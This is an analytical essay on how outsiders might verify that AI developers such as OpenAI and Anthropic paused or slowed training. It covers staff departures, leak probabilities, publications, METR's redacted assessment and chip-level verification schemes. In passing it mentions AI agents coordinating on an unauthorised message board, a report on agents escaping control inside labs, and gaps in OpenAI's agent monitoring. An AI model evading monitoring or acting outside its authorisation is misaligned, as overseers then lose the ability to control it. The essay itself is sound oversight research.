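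Moving people to alignment doesn't necessarily slow a company down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement, which he considered the only way to stay at the frontier. He also wrote that progress on alignment had generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples was reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, which adjusts a model based on people's judgements of its answers and was key to training the early AI assistants. Researchers who move from RL to alignment may still be improving the next model.

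### Flat hiring when AI does some of the research

A halt in hiring researchers no longer implies that a developer expects to do less research, though for most of the industry's history it probably did. If AI tools make each of a company's 1,000 researchers 50 per cent more productive, its output rises as much as if it had hired 500 more. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios.

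Anthropic's threshold for automated research makes the problem worse, because a model can meet it by being able to replace the company's researchers. A company that crossed this threshold would have little reason to hire more researchers, whether it stopped or carried on at full speed. When outsiders most wanted to know which had happened, a hiring freeze would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and would do little to help them find out.

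Departures might be a more useful sign. If a slowdown lasts a year or more, some of the developer's most ambitious model builders should leave, since they could continue their work at a rival. A company would be foolish to stage this, because it would give competitors its best people and much of what they know. But ordinary competition for staff also causes departures like these. At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta in 2025, according to The Next Web, well before OpenAI paused anything.

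A pause can also help a company keep people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. So a real slowdown might drive out researchers who want to build models quickly and keep those who worry about safety. Outsiders would need to know who was leaving and why, which a count of departures doesn't show.

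### A letter about slowing down later

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. By Trask's count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

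None of this is evidence that any company had slowed. The signers asked for a way to slow down later and explained that competition discouraged any company from slowing alone. The letter is much better evidence that many people inside the companies expected AI research to speed up soon. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a reasonable reply to a chief executive, but less so to an engineer who signed.

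Staff took little risk by signing, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Even so, akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, a GitHub user's saved copy of the first day's list, shows 267 of the 1,134 signers as anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse online. But if nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names from a letter their employers supported, outsiders shouldn't expect many people to put their names to an accusation.

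### The first public word of OpenAI's pause

People at OpenAI mentioned the pause before the company described it. Axios reported Altman as saying that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Mowshowitz referred to a podcast remark of this kind on 29 July, 20 days before OpenAI published any details of the RL pause. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told an audience at the Black Hat cybersecurity conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios.

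These remarks fit OpenAI's 18 August post and make it less likely that the company invented the pause afterwards. They give little indication of how extensive the pause was. Altman's "model training" covers far more than RL on the latest models intended for deployment, and Dalton's phrase could describe a laboratory that had halted most of its research or one that had added some security checks. Both men were also speaking publicly for their employer, so their remarks and the later post are close to a single piece of evidence.

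Staff comments made after OpenAI's post were also weak evidence of a pause. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had "temporarily slowed some frontier training", and his colleague Jason Wolfe welcomed the steps. Pachocki would certainly know what had stopped, but he was repeating the company's announcement almost word for word. A researcher's complaint that the pause had ruined a planned experiment would have been more convincing, especially if it gave a date.

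### People who left

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic researchers who had signed the July letter, resigned in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but judged current models to be low-risk.

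By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

People who resign usually give up a high salary and unvested shares, so there is little reason to doubt that Coxon and Robinson meant what they said. But they were judging whether their employers were responsible, and a company that has slowed by a fifth can still seem reckless to a worried researcher. Such resignations are therefore only weak evidence that a company hasn't slowed. OpenAI's reply revealed even less about its pace, because it described a policy rather than a particular pause.

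OpenAI also dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was investigating it independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told it was because she had access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for recruiting and had asked the company to remove. OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute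 over AI risks* (2026).

In a four-page letter on 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let outside safety experts work inside the company. They said colleagues had become afraid to speak. Press accounts of the letter mention no claim that the August pause was false or exaggerated. At least two of the three were well placed to hear if it was and no longer had jobs to protect, so their silence is modest evidence for OpenAI's account of the pause, though they may still have been bound by confidentiality agreements.

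### How many people would have to keep quiet?

It is tempting to argue that a company with thousands of employees could never fake a pause, because somebody would talk. The argument depends mostly on how many employees would know. Suppose that *n* people know that a claimed pause is false, and that each has a probability *p* of exposing it, independently of the others. Then

P(nobody talks) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

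The table gives the result for some invented values.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of talking | Each has a 1% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 74% |
| 300 | 74% | 5% |

The lie would almost certainly be exposed if 300 people knew about it and each was fairly willing to talk, but it would almost certainly stay hidden if only 30 reluctant people knew. The assumption that each person decides independently whether to talk is also doubtful, because one person's disclosure may encourage others and one dismissal may frighten the whole group.

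More than 30 people probably know about a large RL run at OpenAI. At least seven of the OpenAI staff who signed the July letter gave job titles in pretraining or RL, and 3.3 per cent of the company's staff had signed. Engineers who run the computing clusters would also notice a big job. OpenAI's new monitoring adds to the number who would know, since it covers all RL training with tools on the company's stronger models and sends alerts to its safety, security and research teams.

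But OpenAI had begun to limit what its employees could see. SiliconANGLE (2025) described how the company walled off code, data and even conversations between teams, including during its work on the o1 reasoning model. Employees can also misunderstand what they do see. One OpenAI team noticed an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Employees could not have leaked the full story in June because nobody at the company knew it.

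Still, OpenAI is not good at keeping secrets. Platformer heard within weeks that the company had broken up a team of seven. On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind the model. The three dismissed employees later denied being the source for the article's account of monitoring concerns. If reporters can learn this much, they would have a fair chance of hearing about a large training run that OpenAI claimed to have stopped, at least if OpenAI kept up the claim for months rather than two weeks.

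Confidentiality and money both make people less likely to talk. The Hill reported on a 2024 letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. That spring, Vox had revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the practice, but employees who hold shares still have a reason to keep quiet, because exposing a false pause would probably reduce the value of their own shares and their colleagues'. That reason weakens once they can sell their shares, as Anthropic's staff will eventually be able to do through its stock market listing.

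California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs might have to rely on general employment law, and the act doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. If a false statement misled investors, a whistleblower could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission despite a confidentiality agreement and, if the penalties exceeded $1 million, receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected.

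An employee who knew that a pause was false could report it lawfully, and might even profit, without the public hearing about it for years. The bigger problem with treating employees' silence as evidence of a real pause is that a company seldom needs to lie. Anthropic worded its August statement about RL environments so loosely that its employees could hardly have shown it to be false. Employees' silence is good evidence only for claims precise enough that an employee would know if they were false.

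### Flyorov and the missing papers

Publications can reveal a change of effort even if nobody talks, and the best-known case is from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything. By early 1942 Flyorov was an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, and he went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and he also found that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which had been one of the busiest subjects in physics two years before.

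Flyorov correctly concluded that the Americans had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission voluntarily in 1940, and the government had since taken over the research. Flyorov's letter may have made less difference than the legend suggests, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb, as David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

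The inference was good but not certain. Many physicists had moved to radar and other war work, so papers on fission would have become scarcer in any case. But nearly all the important physicists stopped publishing in a promising field at about the same time, and nobody followed up a discovery that plainly deserved it. It would be hard to explain all of that by a loss of interest alone.

A drop in publications can be mistaken for a slowdown. American papers on fission disappeared because the work was speeding up. Someone who measured effort by counting publications would have concluded in 1942 that the Americans were giving up on fission, a few months before they built the first nuclear reactor.

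### What AI developers still publish

AI developers became more secretive well before the pauses. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. The company cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

Google DeepMind had long published more freely than its rivals. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that it had tightened its publication rules, though nobody suggested that it was doing less research. The company now held back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One current researcher said that the company had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with GPT-4.

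*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added new companies, which probably accounts for part of the fall, but the result doesn't suggest that developers were becoming more open.

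A drop in papers after August 2026 would therefore be hard to interpret, and it would also come late. Under a six-month embargo, work a laboratory finished in July 2026 would appear in January 2027. If the laboratory then paused research for six weeks, the gap would appear in the first months of 2027, when the laboratory could already have been working normally for half a year. AI writing tools could also raise the number of papers without any increase in research.

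OpenAI kept publishing about safety. On 18 August it promised to share "substantially more" of its alignment research, and between 7 August and 28 September it published at least six posts on the risks of its models and its plans for handling them. The account of the Hugging Face incident contains the most research. OpenAI's investigators found, for example, that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The people who did this work might otherwise have been improving models, but a company would investigate a serious break-in whether or not it had slowed.

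### Which papers would show a change of effort?

Who writes a company's papers is probably more revealing than how many it publishes. If researchers known for their work on pretraining or RL began to publish mainly on alignment, and kept doing so for a year or two, the company would have given up a good deal of the time they could have spent on capabilities. It could add well-known researchers' names to papers they had hardly worked on, but they and the real authors would have to go along with it. Outsiders could also check whether these researchers were still credited on new models.

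Experiments that use a lot of computing power would be another sign. Suppose a developer trained several versions of a near-frontier model just to find out which training methods made it deceptive, and published enough detail for outsiders to estimate the computing power used. The developer could have used those chips to build a better product. This still wouldn't prove that it had slowed down, since a developer whose supply of chips triples every year has enough for both, and a method that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful to customers.

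A burst of safety papers is the easiest sign to stage. A company that reviews papers before publication may have a stock of finished ones that it can release in the week it announces a pause. It can also relabel existing work, because much research on monitoring or reliability could be called either "safety" or "product" work. Outsiders can partly guard against this by checking which models the researchers tested. If the papers all concern models that are a year old, the company probably did most of the work before the pause.

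In Spence's terms, the most convincing publication would be one that would do the most harm to a company still racing, such as a full description of its best training method. A company that had given up the race would lose much less by publishing it. But publishing would also give the method to every competitor still racing, so a company that had slowed down out of caution would have the strongest reason to keep it secret.

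## Reports by outside evaluators with inside access

Staff at an AI company know what it has stopped, but many have reasons to keep quiet. An outside evaluator may be freer to speak if the company opens its internal records and lets the evaluator publish a conclusion. Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in August 2026. On 5 November, METR published the resulting "high-access assessment", a study based on a developer's non-public data and interviews with its staff. METR also published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report that day.

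Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while METR was at work. The timing was awkward for Anthropic because METR then concluded that Amodei's own company was speeding up.

### What METR was allowed to see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR specifies that Anthropic supplied measurements of its pretraining and RL, the computing power used for each, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts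 for a future model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so METR relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more than it had expected.

To deceive an evaluator under these conditions, a company would have to falsify test scores and computing records so that they matched each other and what about fifteen employees said in interviews. Leaving things out would be much easier. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The reason may have been harmless, such as the difficulty of sorting jobs into those two categories. But the check would have been unusually useful for detecting a slowdown, because a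 company can move chips from improving its models to making them safer without changing its total computing bill.

### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. At those rates, a year would bring about 16 months or three years of progress at the earlier pace.

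The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR tried several methods of fitting separate growth rates to the scores before October 2025 and the scores since.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
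| Index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 rules out no change only if METR put the right models into the analysis and made the right assumptions, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

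Task difficulty probably matters so much partly because Anthropic's models now get few test questions wrong. On the S-shaped logistic curve usually used for such an index, a rise from 90 to 95 per cent on a test counts for 3.7 times as much capability as a rise from 50 to 55. Near the top of a test, a modest error in estimating how hard the last few tasks are therefore causes a large error in the estimated pace of progress.

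The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offered two explanations for why the acceleration looks smaller when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would account for part of the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor measure of Anthropic's progress. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Todd similarly suggested in the spring that Mythos partly reflected Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and the public evidence does not rule this out.

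The claim that Anthropic sped up is much better supported than the claim that it doubled its pace, because even the bottom of METR's widest range, 1.1, is above the old rate. For someone who wants to know whether the company slowed down in the year to October 2026, the finding that it sped up is more important than the size of the increase.

### What the unreleased models add

The scores of public models alone were still consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos, but METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in August and had no plans to sell.

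An analyst who adds models like this to a chart has to decide how to date them. Suppose a company gives its staff model A on 1 May and releases it on 1 July. It gives them a stronger model, B, on 1 June and never releases it. If the analyst dates A by its release and B by its internal use, the stronger model appears a month before the weaker one, and the trend comes out wrong. METR avoided this by dating each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This also removes the effect of release holds, since Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public for two months doesn't change when its staff started using it.

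The newer internal models made a lasting increase in pace look more likely than a single jump. If Mythos was a one-time jump, models in October 2026 should still have been about 5.8 points above Anthropic's old AECI trend line, as Mythos was. If the pace had doubled in October 2025 from the old 13.6 points a year, they should have been about 13.6 points above the line after a year, and the gap should have kept growing.

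Mowshowitz reports that the additional models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7, a figure in Anthropic's technical report on a Haiku model, to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The additional models mattered mainly because they fit a faster trend.

They are also the hardest part of the chart for outsiders to check. Epoch or METR can retest a public model if its score looks suspicious, but only Anthropic had tested these. The public tests are also becoming less useful. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe research-related abilities as "getting harder to measure".

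### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. An outsider who watched only chips and data centres would therefore have missed it, even with perfect information about training compute.

METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but called this judgement very uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate means that if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Other factors probably did more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

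Brinsa reports that, according to another researcher, trying out an idea used to take a day or two of work, so some experiments never happened, but staff were now testing far more ideas with AI's help. Models could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life". The acceleration METR described still came mostly from people working faster.

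In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster than normal training methods would have to improve to explain a faster overall pace of AI progress. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted version.) Anthropic's example illustrates the first part of the reasoning. In it, doubling the pace means increasing the effective scale of training 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, the efficiency of training methods has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, widened to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

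Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which gives

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same chips, the company needs nine times as much labour to triple the rate and four times as much to double it. But faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raised the estimate to perhaps 10 times.

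Anthropic employees gave a similar number in informal polls on the company's Slack in October, saying its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and the close match with Cotra's figure may be luck. If labour counted for 70 per cent of discovery instead of half, the estimate of nine times as much labour would fall to about five times. Staff also have no obvious way to know how long their work would have taken without the model.

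*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR looked or how close any bottleneck might be.

### The August risk report and "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, two days after METR started work. The report covered the period to 15 July and said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this the same day, and a reader would reasonably have concluded that the factor was around 1.5.

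METR had a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

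The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. A factor of 2 matters a great deal under Anthropic's policy, and readers could not have known that the company was within 2 per cent of it by one of its own measures. They found out 83 days later. In the meantime, Anthropic announced a partial pause, called for the field to slow down and filed to sell shares.

In its review of this report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it since. METR's factor of 2 is not directly comparable with the policy's, because METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires double the *fastest* sustained pace that Anthropic achieved before AI contributed much. If Anthropic was slow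 during METR's baseline period, it could have doubled that average without reaching the policy's threshold.

METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's reporting before. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

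METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do the research alone, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument. METR's November assessment was about this possibility.

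METR's May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes Anthropic's February report as relying substantially on non-public evidence. METR reviewed the reasoning but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, a limit that applies to much of this work.

### Redactions and who controlled them

METR controlled its methods and conclusions in the November assessment, and Anthropic controlled which non-public facts could appear. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was causing most of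 the current acceleration, so the 80 per cent figure has almost no public support.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's argument has some merit, because publishing the details of a method that has doubled one company's pace could speed up the rest of the industry. But the same argument would justify withholding nearly anything that showed how fast a developer was moving, and the developer decides when it applies.

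Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that its redacted evidence was stronger than the evidence it could publish. That may be right, but METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An outsider who read the full version might therefore be more convinced that Anthropic had sped up, but not much better able to estimate by how much.

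Anthropic's formal powers over METR's text had shrunk by then. METR staff had reviewed another part of the August report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing and asked only for minor changes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the arrangement it announced on 15 October. The company can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

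So Anthropic censored nothing in the earlier case, when it had the power to block the whole review, probably because the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. It removed most of the best evidence when its powers were narrower. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* fits the same pattern. It dealt with the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important beyond what the report points out. Training methods and the pace of research are closer than that risk to what these companies sell, and also to what someone would need to see to verify a slowdown.

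### How far to trust the evaluator

Because so much evidence is missing, readers' confidence in the assessment depends largely on how much they trust METR. METR said this was more trust than would be ideal.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Donations fund METR, which said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it would not go bankrupt if Anthropic broke off relations. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

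Access is the more serious kind of dependence. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the companies they study or depend on them. But METR can only write reports like this one if a developer gives it access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator in that position might soften its complaints without intending to. METR publicly criticised the August wording and announced that most of the best evidence was missing, which suggests that it did not soften its complaints much.

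It also helps to ask which answer each side would have preferred. Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt as having predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who find the opposite of what they expected are less likely to have read their own opinions into the data. Anthropic's interests are harder to work out. Evidence of rapid progress might please investors two weeks before the company's shares began trading, but it could also attract regulators, and it was awkward given Amodei's call for restraint.

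The strongest reason to believe METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic did not dispute it. A company that had slowed down and wanted credit for it would have had good reason to object. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, although it was hard to say by how much. The two accounts are not independent, because both come from Anthropic's data.

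A larger group could read the full version without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the details. Legislators could then judge the redactions without rivals seeing the redacted details, unless someone leaked them. Every additional reader is a security risk, and evaluators are already targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

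### Has any outsider confirmed a pause?

METR was well placed to check Anthropic's August pause. It had data on the computing power used for RL, and it arrived on 12 August, when the halt on higher-risk RL environments was probably still in force. But METR set out to measure acceleration, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, which covers gaps as well as findings, does not mention the pause. METR's publication list up to November 2026 contains no report confirming that Anthropic or OpenAI halted any training.

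Nor does the acceleration figure settle the matter indirectly. Suppose that Anthropic had made no progress whatever for four weeks of the year. If it moved at 2.06 times its old pace for the other 48 weeks, the average would be

2.06 × 48 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.9

which is what METR measured. The difference between 1.9 and 2.06 is tiny compared with an interval that runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the real pause stopped only part of one kind of training. METR's result is compatible with a complete four-week halt and with no halt at all.

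METR's assessment is also compatible with a slowdown that began late in the period. If Anthropic had moved at twice its old pace for ten months and at the old pace for the last two, the average would be 1.83 times the old pace. The effect would be even harder to see because much of the training for models that reached staff in September or October happened earlier. The assessment is strong evidence that Anthropic did not slow down over the year as a whole, but it provides very little evidence about the weeks after Amodei's September essay.

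Outside evaluators had direct knowledge of one of Anthropic's stops, the halt it reported in their cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. They would know whether their own tests had been running, so they could have contradicted Anthropic without seeing its internal records. This doesn't confirm anything about training, however, since a company can turn away testers and continue to train models.

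Researchers from METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found gaps in it.

Government institutes could in principle check whether a company has paused. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so the people and contacts exist. But access to a model, which lets an institute test for dangerous abilities, isn't enough to confirm a pause. For that, the institute would need access to the company's schedule of work. An institute may have asked for this privately, and the public would not necessarily know.

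To confirm a pause like Anthropic's, an evaluator would first need a precise claim to check, listing the RL environments that had stopped and the dates on which they stopped and restarted. It would need to see all of the company's large jobs from several weeks before the pause until several weeks after, because the chips might have moved to other training. It would also have to choose for itself which records to examine and which engineers to interview. METR had much of this access in the autumn, but Anthropic's right to refuse requests would be a bigger weakness when checking a pause than when measuring a year's progress. A single missing file could be the one showing that a job ran during the pause.

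Publishing whether a developer paused or slowed should be easier than publishing an assessment of acceleration. A sentence such as "Anthropic stopped RL on a third of its environments from 1 to 22 August" (the numbers are invented) would not help rivals train a model, so Anthropic's reason for redacting most of METR's evidence would hardly apply.

The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November gives outside evaluators a better opportunity. Six METR employees had been working in Anthropic's offices since October, with company equipment and access to internal tools much like an employee's. They were there before the delay began and will be there when it ends if the arrangement lasts into January. They could report whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, whether another large run took its place, and when the delayed pretraining began.

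## Technical checks that could confirm a halted training run

METR's staff at Anthropic can read the company's records, but the company's own software generates them. Engineers have proposed ways to collect evidence that is much harder for a developer to alter and that outsiders can check without seeing the model's weights or the training method. Much of this work is meant for agreements between rival countries, which would not trust each other's claims.

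*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of verification options, borrows a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency checks that a state's declaration is correct (the listed material is there) and complete (the state has left nothing off the list). Completeness is harder to confirm for a pause. A developer can easily show an inspector one stopped run, but to show that it isn't doing the same work elsewhere, it has to account for every other large group of chips it controls.

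### Counting the chips

An inspector first needs an inventory of chips, because every other check covers only the chips the inspector knows about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey, notes that physical inspections and continuous monitoring can establish the number and type of chips in a data centre. The inspector can then ignore sites too small for a large run, though this becomes less safe as developers get better at spreading one run across several small sites.

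The cloud companies that own most of the developers' chips would also have to take part. That may help, since they have their own records of which customer used which machines.

An inventory shows where a large run could happen but not whether one is happening. It would be nearly enough to confirm a halt if the developer switched off everything on it, but according to the survey, that would be very costly because the same kinds of chip also do useful work that an agreement would allow.

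### Logs that an inspector can re-run

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that much of the later work builds on. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a cryptographic hash of the weights in the chip's memory. A hash is a short number computed from data. It changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can work out the data from it.

The developer also keeps a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and signs it digitally so that later changes would be obvious. An inspector picks some chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks which run produced those fingerprints. To check the answer, the inspector starts from one saved copy of the weights, repeats the next stretch of training from the transcript and compares the result with the next saved copy. Governments would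 track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the scheme.

The inspector needs to check only a sample. Suppose each record covers one chip for one hour, and a fraction *f* of the records belong to a run that the developer says it has stopped. If the inspector checks *s* records at random, and a check always exposes a false record, then

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

Checking randomly chosen chips works well for finding large secret training runs but poorly for finding small experiments. A 95 per cent chance of detection takes 29 checks if the run uses 10 per cent of the chips, 299 if it uses 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if it uses 0.1 per cent.

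Repeating a stretch of training exactly is difficult because different types of chip add up numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. The same training therefore produces slightly different weights, and the differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, dealt with this by training at higher precision, rounding at intermediate steps and recording which way borderline values were rounded so that the checker could round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million weights, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

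### Telling training from serving

An inspector may also be able to tell from a chip's physical behaviour whether it is training a model or running a finished one. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips compute together and then stop to exchange results. Their power use falls by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that serve customers have no such common rhythm, because the mix of requests constantly changes.

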